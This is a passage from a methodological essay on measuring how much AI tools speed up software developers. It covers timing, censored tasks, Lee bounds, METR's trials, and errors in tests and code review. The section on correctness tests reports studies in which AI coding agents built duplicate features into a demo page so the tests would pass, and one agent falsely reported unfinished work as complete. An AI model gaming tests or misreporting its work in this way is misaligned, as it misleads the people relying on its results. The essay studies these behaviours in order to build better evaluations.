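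The standard also has to define time, which is harder now that AI agents work unattended. Suppose a task takes a developer an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 5 minutes giving instructions, leaves the agent to run for 30 and spends 10 checking the result. The speedup is 4 (60/15) if only the developer's active time counts, but 1.33 (60/45) if the agent's running time counts too. Active time measures how much labour the task took, while elapsed time measures how soon the result was ready. If the developer spends those 30 minutes on another task in the same study, counting elapsed time for both tasks counts that half hour twice.

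METR reports that some developers in its follow-up trial found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. The first trial mostly avoided this problem because developers in the AI arm spent only about 4% of their time waiting for output. The simplest remedy is to record both active and elapsed time, and to have developers log each switch between tasks.

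### A checklist for a real issue

One task in METR's trial involved a function that splits text into sentences. The function split "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into three sentences, one for each exclamation mark, and the issue listed two similar examples. The developer predicted that the task would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. It was assigned to the arm without AI and took 24 minutes, with no further work after review.

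The examples make clear what the fault is, but not whether the fix needs new tests or how much of the function the developer may rewrite. A checklist written before the task was assigned could have specified both.

| Item | Condition |
|---|---|
| Required behaviour | The function returns each of the three examples as one sentence. Text whose sentences all end in a single mark gives the same result as before. |
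| Tests | All existing tests pass. New tests cover the three examples and a run of marks in the middle of a paragraph. |
| Documentation | The function's help page includes one of the examples. |
| Scope limits | The change leaves abbreviations and all other functions alone. Further improvements go into a new issue, with their own time. |
| Who decides | A maintainer who didn't write the change, and doesn't know the arm, checks every condition. A second maintainer settles disputes. |
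| Timing | Timing starts when the developer opens the issue and ends when the maintainer accepts the last condition. Active work counts, including work after review. Waiting for the maintainer doesn't count. Waiting for an AI tool counts unless the developer turns to another task. |

Suppose the 24 minutes of work by hand met every condition, and the three examples were first correct at 18 minutes. Another developer, using an AI agent, has the examples correct at 6 minutes, but the agent has also rewritten the handling of abbreviations and added no tests. If timing stopped when the examples were correct, the speedup would be 18/6, or 3. Under the checklist, the maintainer sends the change back. The developer spends another 9 minutes restoring the old handling of abbreviations, adding the tests and updating the help page, so the speedup is 24/15, or 1.6.

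### Work that ordinary practice would skip

Many developers wouldn't write four tests and a help-page example for such a small fix. If a study requires everyone to write them, it times work that people don't normally do, and the speedup may not apply to their usual work.

A very strict standard for finished work can push the measured speedup either way. Suppose a task ordinarily takes 60 minutes by hand and 50 with AI, a speedup of 1.2. If the standard adds documentation that takes 30 minutes by hand and 5 with AI, the speedup rises to 90/55, or 1.6. If it instead adds tidying that takes 5 minutes on hand-written code and 20 on AI-written code, the speedup falls to 65/70, or 0.93, a slight slowdown. So researchers can't defend a very strict standard as the cautious choice.

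Some evidence links formal requirements to slower work. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) covers 42,957 merged pull requests in Galaxy, a community software project for scientific workflows. Pull requests with a checklist took a median of 0.93 days to merge, against 0.22 for the rest, and those that mentioned tests took 0.81 days against 0.12. These are calendar times, and larger changes probably have checklists more often and take longer to merge, so the figures don't show that the requirements slow the work.

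A written standard can also help the AI directly. A developer in the AI arm can paste the checklist into the tool, giving it clearer instructions than a typical two-line issue would. Researchers could withhold some of the conditions from the workers, but they would then be judging people on requirements those people hadn't been told about.

The objection is a good reason to set the standard at the level a project already enforces. METR in effect did this by relying on each project's own reviewers, and researchers who use a checklist can do it explicitly by copying in the project's rules for contributors. A script that a researcher will run once and delete may only need to produce the right number.

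However, ordinary practice may differ between the arms. If people who use AI now write tests that they used to skip, there is no single customary level to copy. The quality-constant speedup then measures how much faster people do the same work, and leaves out what they gain by doing different work. Respondents to METR's survey seem to have made a similar distinction, estimating a 3x change in their speed but only a 1.4x to 2x change in the value of their work.

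Researchers can use more than one level of completion. They can record the time when the required behaviour first works, at submission, and when the output meets the whole checklist, then report a speedup for each. Software tools already log most of these moments. A reader who considers the full checklist excessive can use the speedup for an earlier point, knowing which work it leaves out.

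## Analysing tasks that never reach the standard

With a strict standard, some tasks go unfinished because a developer gives up, a reviewer never approves the change, or the study ends while someone is still working. These tasks are censored, meaning their finishing times are unknown because work or observation stopped first. Leaving them out is the easiest option, but it can badly distort the estimated speedup.

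Suppose a study has ten tasks in each arm, five easy and five hard. Without AI, the easy tasks take 60 minutes and the hard ones 180, a mean of 120. With AI they would take 40 and 160 if people worked on every task until it met the standard. The mean would be 100 and the speedup 1.2. But the developers in the AI arm abandon four of the hard tasks after 100 minutes each. If the researchers drop those four, the AI arm has five easy tasks left and one hard one, with a mean of

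$$\frac{5 \times 40 + 160}{6} = 60 \text{ minutes},$$

and the apparent speedup is 120/60, or 2.0. Random assignment had given both arms the same mix of tasks, and dropping the failures undid that. Keeping the four tasks but entering 100 minutes for each, as though they had been finished, isn't much better. The AI mean is then 76 minutes and the speedup 1.58.

Dropping failed tasks from the arm without AI has the opposite effect. If people had finished every task with AI but abandoned four hard ones without it, dropping those four would leave a mean of 80 minutes without AI and 100 with it, so AI would appear to slow people down.

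METR's estimates of how long tasks take people may have a similar weakness. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that the people METR timed could drop tasks they weren't making progress on and mostly had to stop at eight hours, and that METR averaged only the successful runs. Averaging that way would make hard tasks look shorter than they are.

### Why a quality score in the regression doesn't help

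Researchers who have scored every output might instead keep all the tasks and add the score to the regression to compare times at equal quality. But AI can change the score, so an output produced with AI and one produced without it may have equal scores even though the tasks differed in difficulty.

Take the same twenty tasks, all of them finished this time, and suppose reviewers mark each output out of 10. By hand, the easy tasks score 8 and the hard ones 6. AI lowers every score by two points, to 6 and 4. The equation

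$$T = 540 - 140\,\text{AI} - 60\,Q,$$

where $T$ is the time in minutes, $Q$ is the score and $\text{AI}$ marks the arm as before, fits all twenty times exactly. It seems to show that AI saves 140 minutes at equal quality. The observed saving is only 20 minutes per task, and the saving at equal quality should be smaller still, because the AI-assisted outputs are worse. The adjustment has moved the estimate in the wrong direction. The only score found in both arms is 6, and there the regression compares easy tasks done with AI to hard tasks done by hand.

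If AI instead raised every score by two points, the same method would show AI adding 100 minutes to each task, even though AI made the work both faster and better.

When an analysis adjusts for quality scores, adding forecasts of task difficulty helps only to the extent that they capture what affects both score and time, and forecasts made before the work starts can't capture all of it. Dropping failures is a cruder way to adjust for quality, since it compares only the outputs that met the standard. Quality belongs among the study's results, so researchers can report it next to the times or convert it into repair time and add that to each task's time.

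### Finishing the work or estimating the missing times

The most direct remedy is to keep people working until every output meets the standard. In the example, the four abandoned tasks would each take another 60 minutes, and the speedup would be 1.2. If a developer gives up on the AI tool and finishes by hand, that time still counts toward the AI arm, because AI was allowed on the task.

Having someone finish the incomplete tasks later assumes that every task can be finished, and that finishing it for the study takes about as long as finishing it normally would. Someone who returns to a task after three weeks has to relearn the code, and someone new may need longer. A few tasks may also be impossible, and even one of these leaves the mean completion time undefined.

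Survival analysis uses the partial information in a censored task. Medical researchers developed these methods for patients who are still alive when a study ends. For a task abandoned after 100 minutes, the researchers know that it would have taken more than 100. The standard estimate, the Kaplan–Meier curve, tracks the share of tasks still unfinished at each moment. In the AI arm, all ten tasks are unfinished until minute 40, when the five easy ones finish and the share falls to a half. The four abandoned tasks leave the record at minute 100 without counting as finished. At minute 160 the one task still under observation finishes, and the share falls to zero. The area under the curve is the estimated mean:

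$$40 \times 1 + 120 \times 0.5 = 100 \text{ minutes}.$$

The method recovers the correct speedup of 1.2 because it uses the time for the one hard task that somebody finished to estimate the time for the four that nobody did. It assumes that abandoned tasks would have taken as long as those still in progress when they were abandoned, but developers may well abandon the tasks that are going worst. If the four would have taken 300 minutes each, the true AI mean is 156 minutes and AI slows people down, with a speedup of 0.77. The survival estimate would still be 1.2, and nothing in the data would reveal the error.

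Forecasts make the assumption easier to accept. A regression for log time can include censored tasks by maximising

$$L = \prod_{\text{finished}} f(t_i) \prod_{\text{censored}} S(t_i),$$

where $f(t_i)$ is the model's probability density for finishing at time $t_i$, and $S(t_i)$ is its probability of still being unfinished then. With the arm and the forecast in the model, abandoned tasks have to resemble only the other tasks in the same arm with similar forecasts. A developer who quits because a task turned out worse than forecast still breaks the assumption.

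### Capping the time

Researchers can avoid guessing how long unfinished tasks would have taken by capping each task's time at a fixed limit before taking the mean. They count any task that runs past the cap at the cap's value, even if someone finishes it later. With a cap of 100 minutes, every hard task in the example counts as 100, so the means are 80 minutes without AI and 70 with it, and the speedup is 1.14.

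The only requirement is that people keep working on each task until they finish it or reach the cap. However, the result describes only the time before the cap, and it can change a good deal if the cap changes.

| Cap | Mean without AI | Mean with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 60 | 50 | 1.20 |
| 100 minutes | 80 | 70 | 1.14 |
| 160 minutes | 110 | 100 | 1.10 |
| 180 minutes | 120 | 100 | 1.20 |

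The last two rows would require the developers to continue the four tasks they abandoned. Researchers should fix the cap before they see any times, since otherwise they could pick the row whose result they prefer.

Some studies record each failure as taking the full time limit, even when the person stopped earlier or handed in something wrong. With a 180-minute limit, counting the four abandoned tasks as 180 minutes each gives an AI mean of 108 minutes and a speedup of 1.11. With an eight-hour limit, the same work gives a mean of 228 minutes and a speedup of 0.53, because each failure counts as 480 minutes. This method therefore assumes that a failure is equivalent to spending exactly the time limit, which nobody has measured.

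A penalty based on what people would do next is easier to defend. If somebody would redo each abandoned task by hand, the task takes the 100 minutes already spent plus another 180. The mean time with AI is then 148 minutes, and the speedup is 0.81.

For most timed studies, the capped mean is the safest main result, as long as the researchers also report how many tasks in each arm met the standard. It needs the fewest assumptions. Researchers can add a survival estimate for readers who want the speedup over whole tasks.

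### Bounds for tasks that would pass in either arm

Medical statisticians call the problem of dropping failures "truncation by death". *Causal Inference* (2017) gives the example of a treatment's effect on quality of life, which researchers can't measure for patients who have died. Comparing average outcomes among the survivors in each arm is a "natural but crude temptation", according to *A unified framework for bounding causal effects on the always-survivor* (2024), because the treatment may change who survives.

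Principal stratification sorts patients, or tasks, by what would happen in each arm. A task might pass in both arms, only with AI, only without AI, or in neither. Only tasks that would pass in both have two finishing times to compare, so the analysis estimates the speedup for those tasks. People do each task only once, so nobody can tell exactly which tasks would pass in both arms. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that even an infinite sample wouldn't identify the effect, though it would limit the range of possible values.

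Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a simple way to calculate such limits for Job Corps, a large American job-training programme. Wages exist only for people with jobs, and the training may have affected who had one. Lee's method trims the arm with the larger share of observed outcomes until the shares are equal, once by removing the highest values and once by removing the lowest.

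In the example, all ten tasks done without AI pass, and six of the ten done with AI pass. Assume that no task would pass only with AI. Then six tasks in ten would pass with or without AI, and the six that passed with AI, which took 60 minutes on average, are all of this kind. The researchers don't know which six of the ten tasks done by hand to compare them with. The fastest six average 80 minutes and the slowest six average 160, so the speedup is between 80/60 and 160/60, or 1.33 and 2.67.

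The true speedup for those tasks is 1.33, at the lower end of the bounds. The speedup for all tasks is 1.2, which is below the lower bound because the bounds leave out most of the hard tasks. The bounds therefore do not apply to the overall effect of AI.

Forecasts can narrow the range because Lee's method also works within groups of similar subjects. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) notes that the resulting upper bound is never above the basic one. If the forecasts separate easy tasks from hard ones perfectly, only hard tasks need trimming. Every hard task took 180 minutes by hand, so it doesn't matter which ones are trimmed, and both bounds equal 1.33. Real forecasts would leave a wider range.

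Bounds can be calculated from the published figures of the web-server trial by Peng and colleagues. Its average times covered only the people who finished, 35 of 45 with Copilot and 35 of 50 without. If everyone who would finish without Copilot would also finish with it, trimming the Copilot group to equalise the finish rates removes a tenth of its finishers. Even if those people had taken no time, the rest would average 79 minutes, against 161 without Copilot, a speedup of about 2.0 instead of the published 2.3. Under that assumption, and leaving chance aside, excluding people who didn't finish can't explain most of the published speedup.

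Lee's method assumes monotonicity, meaning that AI changes success in only one direction. This is doubtful, because a tool might help a developer finish one task they would otherwise have failed, and cause them to fail another they would otherwise have finished. If the two effects were equally common, both arms would have the same pass rate and Lee's method would trim nothing, even though different tasks were missing from each arm. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (Okamoto, 2023) proposes a weaker, probabilistic version of the assumption. It also adds a restriction on the shape of the outcomes to narrow the bounds, which researchers often find too wide to be useful.

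### METR's late-2025 experiment

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which nearly all these problems occurred. METR began it in August 2025 to update its early-2025 result. It covered 57 developers, 143 code projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers had taken part in the earlier trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer. METR again assigned individual tasks to the arms at random.

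| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from the earlier trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| 47 new | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both intervals include no effect, so chance alone could explain either saving. METR considers the estimates unreliable for other reasons too.

| Problem | Probable effect on the measured speedup |
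|---|---|
| More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. | Too low, because those who expect most from AI are missing |
| Between 30% and 50% of developers withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. | Too low, because tasks with large gains are missing |
| METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. | Too low, if the cut made people less willing to work without AI |
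| Some developers were less likely to finish tasks in the AI-disallowed arm, and one finished none of them. | Probably too low, if the missing tasks were slow ones |
| Some said that code quality, or the amount of documentation and tests, differed between the arms. | Unknown, because METR doesn't report which arm did better |
| Some worked on other tasks while an agent ran, and found it hard to report their time. | Too low if they counted the waiting, too high if they left out brief checks on the agent |
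| Some chose different kinds of tasks because they had agents. | Unclear, and time saved may not match value gained |

Withholding tasks can greatly change the measured speedup. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose someone has nine tasks that take 2 hours with or without AI, and one that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The speedup over all ten is 38/20, or 1.9, but if the tenth is withheld, it is 1. A regression on log time gives long tasks no extra weight, so its estimate would fall less, from about 1.26 to 1.

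Developers withhold tasks before the coin flip, so the two arms remain comparable, but the result no longer describes their normal work. They leave tasks unfinished after the coin flip, which makes the arms differ. Because METR knows how many tasks were unfinished in each arm, Lee's method could in principle put limits on their effect, but the method can't do this for tasks that developers never submitted.

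An analysis of finished tasks would include only AI-assisted times for the developer who finished nothing without AI, and would in effect compare them with other people's times without AI. This would make AI look worse than it is if the developer is slow relative to their forecasts, and better if they are fast.

### How far the selection could move the estimate

METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound on the gain, but very weak evidence of its size. It adds that developers seem to have withheld only a minority of tasks and that only a minority of developers seem to have refused to take part, which limits the bias, but that those who refused may be the heaviest AI users.

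The argument that the estimate is too low is convincing for selection, because the developers gave their reasons themselves, but it is weaker for quality. Among the new developers, a task that takes 100 minutes by hand takes 96 with AI, so four extra minutes of repair to the AI-assisted output would erase the gain. For the ten returning developers, it would take 18 extra minutes of repair. METR judged the differences in quality less serious than the selection, but it did not publish a measurement of their size.

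The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the public data to see how much of the time saved with AI selection might hide. Tasks took 6% less time with AI over the whole sample. The reduction was 12% for tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. The developer with the largest estimated effect saved 25%. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the high end of those observed. This raised the overall saving to about 20%, a speedup of 1.25.

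TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a larger contrast, and describes the 20% figure as a rough estimate, deliberately set high. The figure could still be too low, because developers withheld tasks on which they expected unusually large gains, so the tasks they did submit may be a poor guide to the missing ones.

Some of the missing tasks may exist only because of AI, which makes adding them back more difficult. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) distinguishes the speedup on the tasks people did before they had AI from the speedup on the tasks they choose once they have it. Suppose an engineer spends four hours writing four documents and four hours writing four pull requests. AI then halves the time each pull request takes, and the engineer uses the time saved to write eight instead of four. The old workload would take eight hours without AI and six with it, a speedup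 of 1.33. The new workload would take twelve hours without AI and eight with it, a speedup of 1.5. If the engineer divides time sensibly, the gain in value lies between these two figures.

The gap widens as AI improves. In METR's more extreme example, AI cuts a pull request from five hours to one. The speedup is 1.67 on the old tasks and 3 on the new ones, while value rises by a factor of 2.24. A study that persuaded developers to submit every task they now do with agents would avoid the bias from withheld tasks, but its speedup would probably overstate how much more valuable their work had become.

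### METR's redesigns and later results

METR proposed shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade people to accept working without AI and to finish what they start. It also proposed assigning whole developers to one arm. This would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks, but it would deter even more of the people who rely on AI and measure the effect less precisely. A third option was a fixed task set by METR, which would prevent developers from withholding tasks, though the work would no longer be their own. METR also planned to use questionnaires, tests of AI agents working alone, and records of everyday AI use. It had already begun on the last of these. METR staff analysed 5,305 transcripts of their own work with Claude Code to find an upper limit on the time agents save.

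METR later avoided the problem of missing tasks by surveying 349 technical workers about their work as a whole, but this meant relying on their judgement. It looked closely at seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

In autumn 2026 METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, using model performance, staffing data and interviews instead of timed tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the result as roughly a doubling of the pace at which Anthropic's models improve on well-defined tasks, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to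 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR also used a fixed task in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), giving participants eight hours of active time to make an AI training program run faster. Each participant was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

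This design largely avoids the problem of failed tasks because it has no pass mark and measures the quality of the result throughout the eight hours. The quality standard is whatever the slower group achieved by the end. The speedup of 1.8 is between two AI models, so it can't be compared with speedups over work without AI, and it applies to one task at one level of performance. The Opus 4.6 group didn't reach the Fable 5 group's final level within eight hours, so its time to that level is censored and the speedup there is unknown.

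## Using correctness tests and code review to enforce the standard

In METR's fixed research task, the speed of the finished program was the measure of quality. Most tasks don't produce a number like that, so researchers need another way to decide whether an output meets the standard. Software studies mostly use automatic tests or human review. Both methods produce errors, which can shift the measured speedup even when the researchers record times correctly.

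### What a test suite checks

A test for the program that averages instrument readings might run it on a file containing 10, 20 and 30 with no final line break, and check that the result is 20. The faulty program drops the last reading and returns 15. A proper fix passes this test, but so does a patch that changes every answer of 15 to 20.

A larger test suite would catch that patch, but it would still cover only the cases someone thought to test, and it would check little besides the program's behavior.

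Workers who can run the tests as they go may aim to pass them instead of solving the problem. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two AI coding agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a library, a set of parts that other programs can reuse. Because a library displays nothing by itself, the 222 tests of the table's behaviour ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

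In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In twelve other runs, the agents could run the tests at any time but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. One of these agents never ran the tests, and its work passed 161. The other eleven runs ended with 221 or 222 passes, but in seven of them the demonstration page contained its own copy of at least one major feature, and the library's version was unused or missing. One agent wrote a single file of 1,758 lines with no library and reported the work complete.

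To confirm that the unused features did nothing, the researchers disabled them in the library, and the scores stayed the same. The experiment covers only one task and two agents, and the agent running a Claude model did this less often than the one running a GPT model. But a timed study that stopped at 222 passes would have counted several tasks as finished even though what was requested didn't exist.

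Withholding some test cases exposes this kind of failure. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build other agents. Eleven of their runs scored at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones.

Tests that an AI writes for its own code offer little protection against wrong code. In *FeatureArc* (2026), the hidden-test pass rate was 52.9% for runs in which the agent's own tests passed at the end and 47.9% for runs in which they failed, so the agent's tests barely predicted whether the work was right. *SWE Atlas* (2026) gives an example of why. GPT-5.4 wrote a test for a function that handles incoming mail, but chose a case in which the right answer is zero. The test still passed when the researchers replaced the whole function with a line that returns zero.

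In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) guard against empty tests by running the worker's new tests on the original, broken code and requiring them to fail.

### Passing bad work and rejecting good work

Much of the evidence on test errors comes from SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 past issues from 12 Python projects. AI companies use it to compare coding agents. An agent receives an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and its patch counts as correct if it passes hidden tests from the original pull request. OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen out unfair tasks, and in 2024 released the 500 that remained as SWE-bench Verified.

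Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, looked for incorrect patches among those that SWE-bench had accepted. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developer changed. When the researchers ran each project's full set of tests, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. They then used an AI model to write tests that would reveal differences in behavior between each patch and the developer's own fix, and found differences in 29.6% of the patches. A patch that behaves differently isn't necessarily wrong, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. They estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong.

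In one case, a geometry program failed to create ordinary points when a certain setting was off, because it wrongly classified their coordinates as imaginary. The AI's patch skipped the check for imaginary numbers whenever the setting was off. This removed the error message, but the program would now accept points that actually had imaginary coordinates.

Tests also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of these 138, or about 16% of the whole benchmark.

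In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the fix. One issue was a request for a diagram tool to read type labels in Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the issue, so a working fix fails unless its author happens to choose the same name. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. One task described a single missing answer in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three issues.

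Three experts had reviewed each of these problems before OpenAI released the set. Epoch AI's reference page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% for the error rate and now carries the label "Flawed". In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two AI models judge whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that the tests would reject, and both models answered yes for 23% of the 500 tasks. One of these tasks is to stop a date field from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. Its test requires the exact text "0-0-0" in response, which the issue never mentions.

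Aggarwal and Hu then had an AI model loosen the strict tests and reran 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed. Some of those may still be wrong, since a looser test can also accept incorrect patches. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some of the tests are too strict and others too weak. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task whose tests require a wrong answer because they were written before the project fixed an operator that confused "is one of" with "is not one of".

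Whether graders more often pass bad work or reject good work depends on the tests. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official graders of six benchmarks and found that they were more often too lenient than too strict. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) lists 28 defects in its own study's graders, of which 24 rejected good work and two passed bad work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the AI model. Researchers running an uplift study could easily make the same mistake by recording a test fault as a failure of the AI arm.

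A correctness test can distort the timing by passing bad work, which leaves out repair time, or by rejecting good work, which adds time the task didn't need. Suppose a task takes 120 minutes by hand and 60 with AI, and the test checks an unstated requirement that adds 30 minutes of guessing in both arms. The times become 150 and 90, and the speedup falls from 2.0 to 1.67. If the worker never guesses the requirement, the task's completion time is censored.

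AI models may also have learned the unstated requirement in training. One SWE-bench task requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly specify. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had introduced a parameter of that name in a later version. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. In a timed study based on such tasks, someone with AI could pass at once while someone who wrote an equally good fix by hand kept failing, and the difference would look like a speedup. Researchers can avoid this by using new issues, as METR's trials did.

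Before a study begins, researchers can have several people independently solve a few of the tasks, then run the tests on every solution. If the solutions agree but the tests reject them, the tests are probably wrong. During the study, a worker who believes a hidden test is wrong should be able to appeal to someone who doesn't know which study arm the work came from.

### METR's August 2025 study

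A change that passes tests, even fair ones, isn't necessarily ready to merge. METR studied this gap in August 2025 using 18 tasks from its developer trial (15 from the mathematics library stdlib and three from the Python testing tool Hypothesis). An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without help. Its work passed the original developers' hidden tests in 38% of runs, plus or minus 19 points.

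METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests, at most one per task, and judged that none could be merged as submitted. All 15 had at least three of the five kinds of problem in the table.

| Problem | Outputs that failed the tests (11) | Outputs that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or wrong | 89% | 75% |
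| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

The problems outside the core function were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed them. Four outputs are too few to establish this firmly, but it is what one would expect if the tests check only behaviour.

The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the 15 pull requests mergeable, or 26 minutes for the four that passed the tests. Those averages imply about 48 minutes for the eleven that failed, roughly twice as long. The ceiling of 3 calculated earlier for these tasks comes from the 26 minutes of repair that the passing pull requests would still need.

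These estimates are rough. The reviewers made them by comparing each output with the human version, and they weren't the original developers, who might have worked faster. Both projects are large and have strict rules on tests and documentation, so the same code might need less repair elsewhere. METR also spent only a few hours improving the agent's instructions, and firmer instructions about documentation might have fixed some of the problems in seconds.

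### METR's March 2026 study

In March 2026 METR published a larger study in which four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 pull requests that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified issues in those projects. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change and gave a main reason if they wouldn't. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change.

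To check how consistent such decisions are, METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided every merge rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% merge rate therefore scores 50%.

After this adjustment, the share of the models' changes that passed the tests was still 24 percentage points higher than the share maintainers would merge, compared with 35 points without it. According to METR's summary, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were unfit to merge. Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions, but in others the maintainer found that the change didn't fix the issue or broke other code.

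The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the strictness of those two reviewers may explain part of the variation.

For its main analysis, METR sent maintainers only the changes that passed the tests and assumed they would have rejected the rest. When METR checked this assumption, maintainers accepted changes that had failed the tests on one of 27 issues. That share is much lower than the 23% of tasks on which Aggarwal and Hu found the tests too strict, but the two figures measure different things, because a patch can solve the issue and still be too untidy to merge. The check was also small, and METR didn't choose its patches at random. If maintainers would have accepted more of the failing changes, the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

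Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor normally revises a change after the first review, so the study doesn't show that AI models were unable to write mergeable code. METR also warns against comparing the AI merge rates directly with the 68%, because people had already revised the changes behind that figure until somebody merged them. The newest model in the study dated from late 2025. METR suggests a future study that measures how long AI agents and people take to reach a finished patch, including review and revision, which is close to what a quality-constant speedup requires.

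### Newer models on merge-based tests

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition, is the closest thing to an update. Lu and colleagues had maintainers of 36 open-source projects write tasks and the conditions for merging a solution. Some conditions are blockers, which the maintainer would insist on before merging, and others cover qualities such as readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the conditions that it meets.

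In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest FrontierCode tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that by October Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on a revised version, FrontierCode 1.1. Cognition then released a harder set with 43% more blockers, on which Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%.

The share of changes that clear every blocker must be at least as high as these scores, because a passing change can score less than 100%. Opus 5.5 may therefore have produced mergeable work on at least half of the harder set. Cognition also picks hard tasks and keeps its descriptions short, so the scores understate how often the models' everyday work is mergeable.

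Outsiders can't check much of this, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page is labeled "Not enough info". Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but they apply that figure to all misclassifications in one part of their announcement and only to wrongly accepted solutions in another.

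So models have improved at writing code that maintainers would accept, and METR's figures no longer describe current AI. But some code that passes tests still isn't ready to merge, and neither benchmark measures how many minutes of repair such code now needs.

### How reviewer errors enter the timing

Suppose a study stops timing when a reviewer accepts the work. If the reviewer turns down work that already meets the standard, the developer has to spend time answering comments, and that time counts. Let $p$ be the chance that a reviewer accepts such work, and assume that each review is independent of the last. The average number of reviews until acceptance is $1/p$, so the average number of extra rounds is

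$$\frac{1}{p} - 1 = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The 68% from METR's study gives 0.47 extra rounds. If each round takes the developer 20 minutes, reviewer error adds 9.4 minutes to every task. Times of 120 minutes without AI and 60 with it become 129.4 and 69.4, and the speedup falls from 2.0 to 1.86.

| Acceptable work accepted per review | Extra rounds | Time without AI | Time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
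| 100% | 0 | 120.0 | 60.0 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 122.2 | 62.2 | 1.96 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 125.0 | 65.0 | 1.92 |
| 68% | 0.47 | 129.4 | 69.4 | 1.86 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 140.0 | 80.0 | 1.75 |

The loss is modest here because the tasks are long compared with the extra 9.4 minutes. If AI cut the time from 120 minutes to 12, the same reviewer would reduce the measured speedup from 10x to 6x.

The 68% is an unreliable basis for the calculation. It comes from 47 changes, so chance alone would allow a true rate between about 54% and 80%, which puts the speedup between 1.78 and 1.92. The review was also artificial, because maintainers looked at old changes once, without their usual automatic checks, and couldn't ask the author questions. They estimated that the average human change was 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many rejections may have been over small points that take less than 20 minutes to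 settle.

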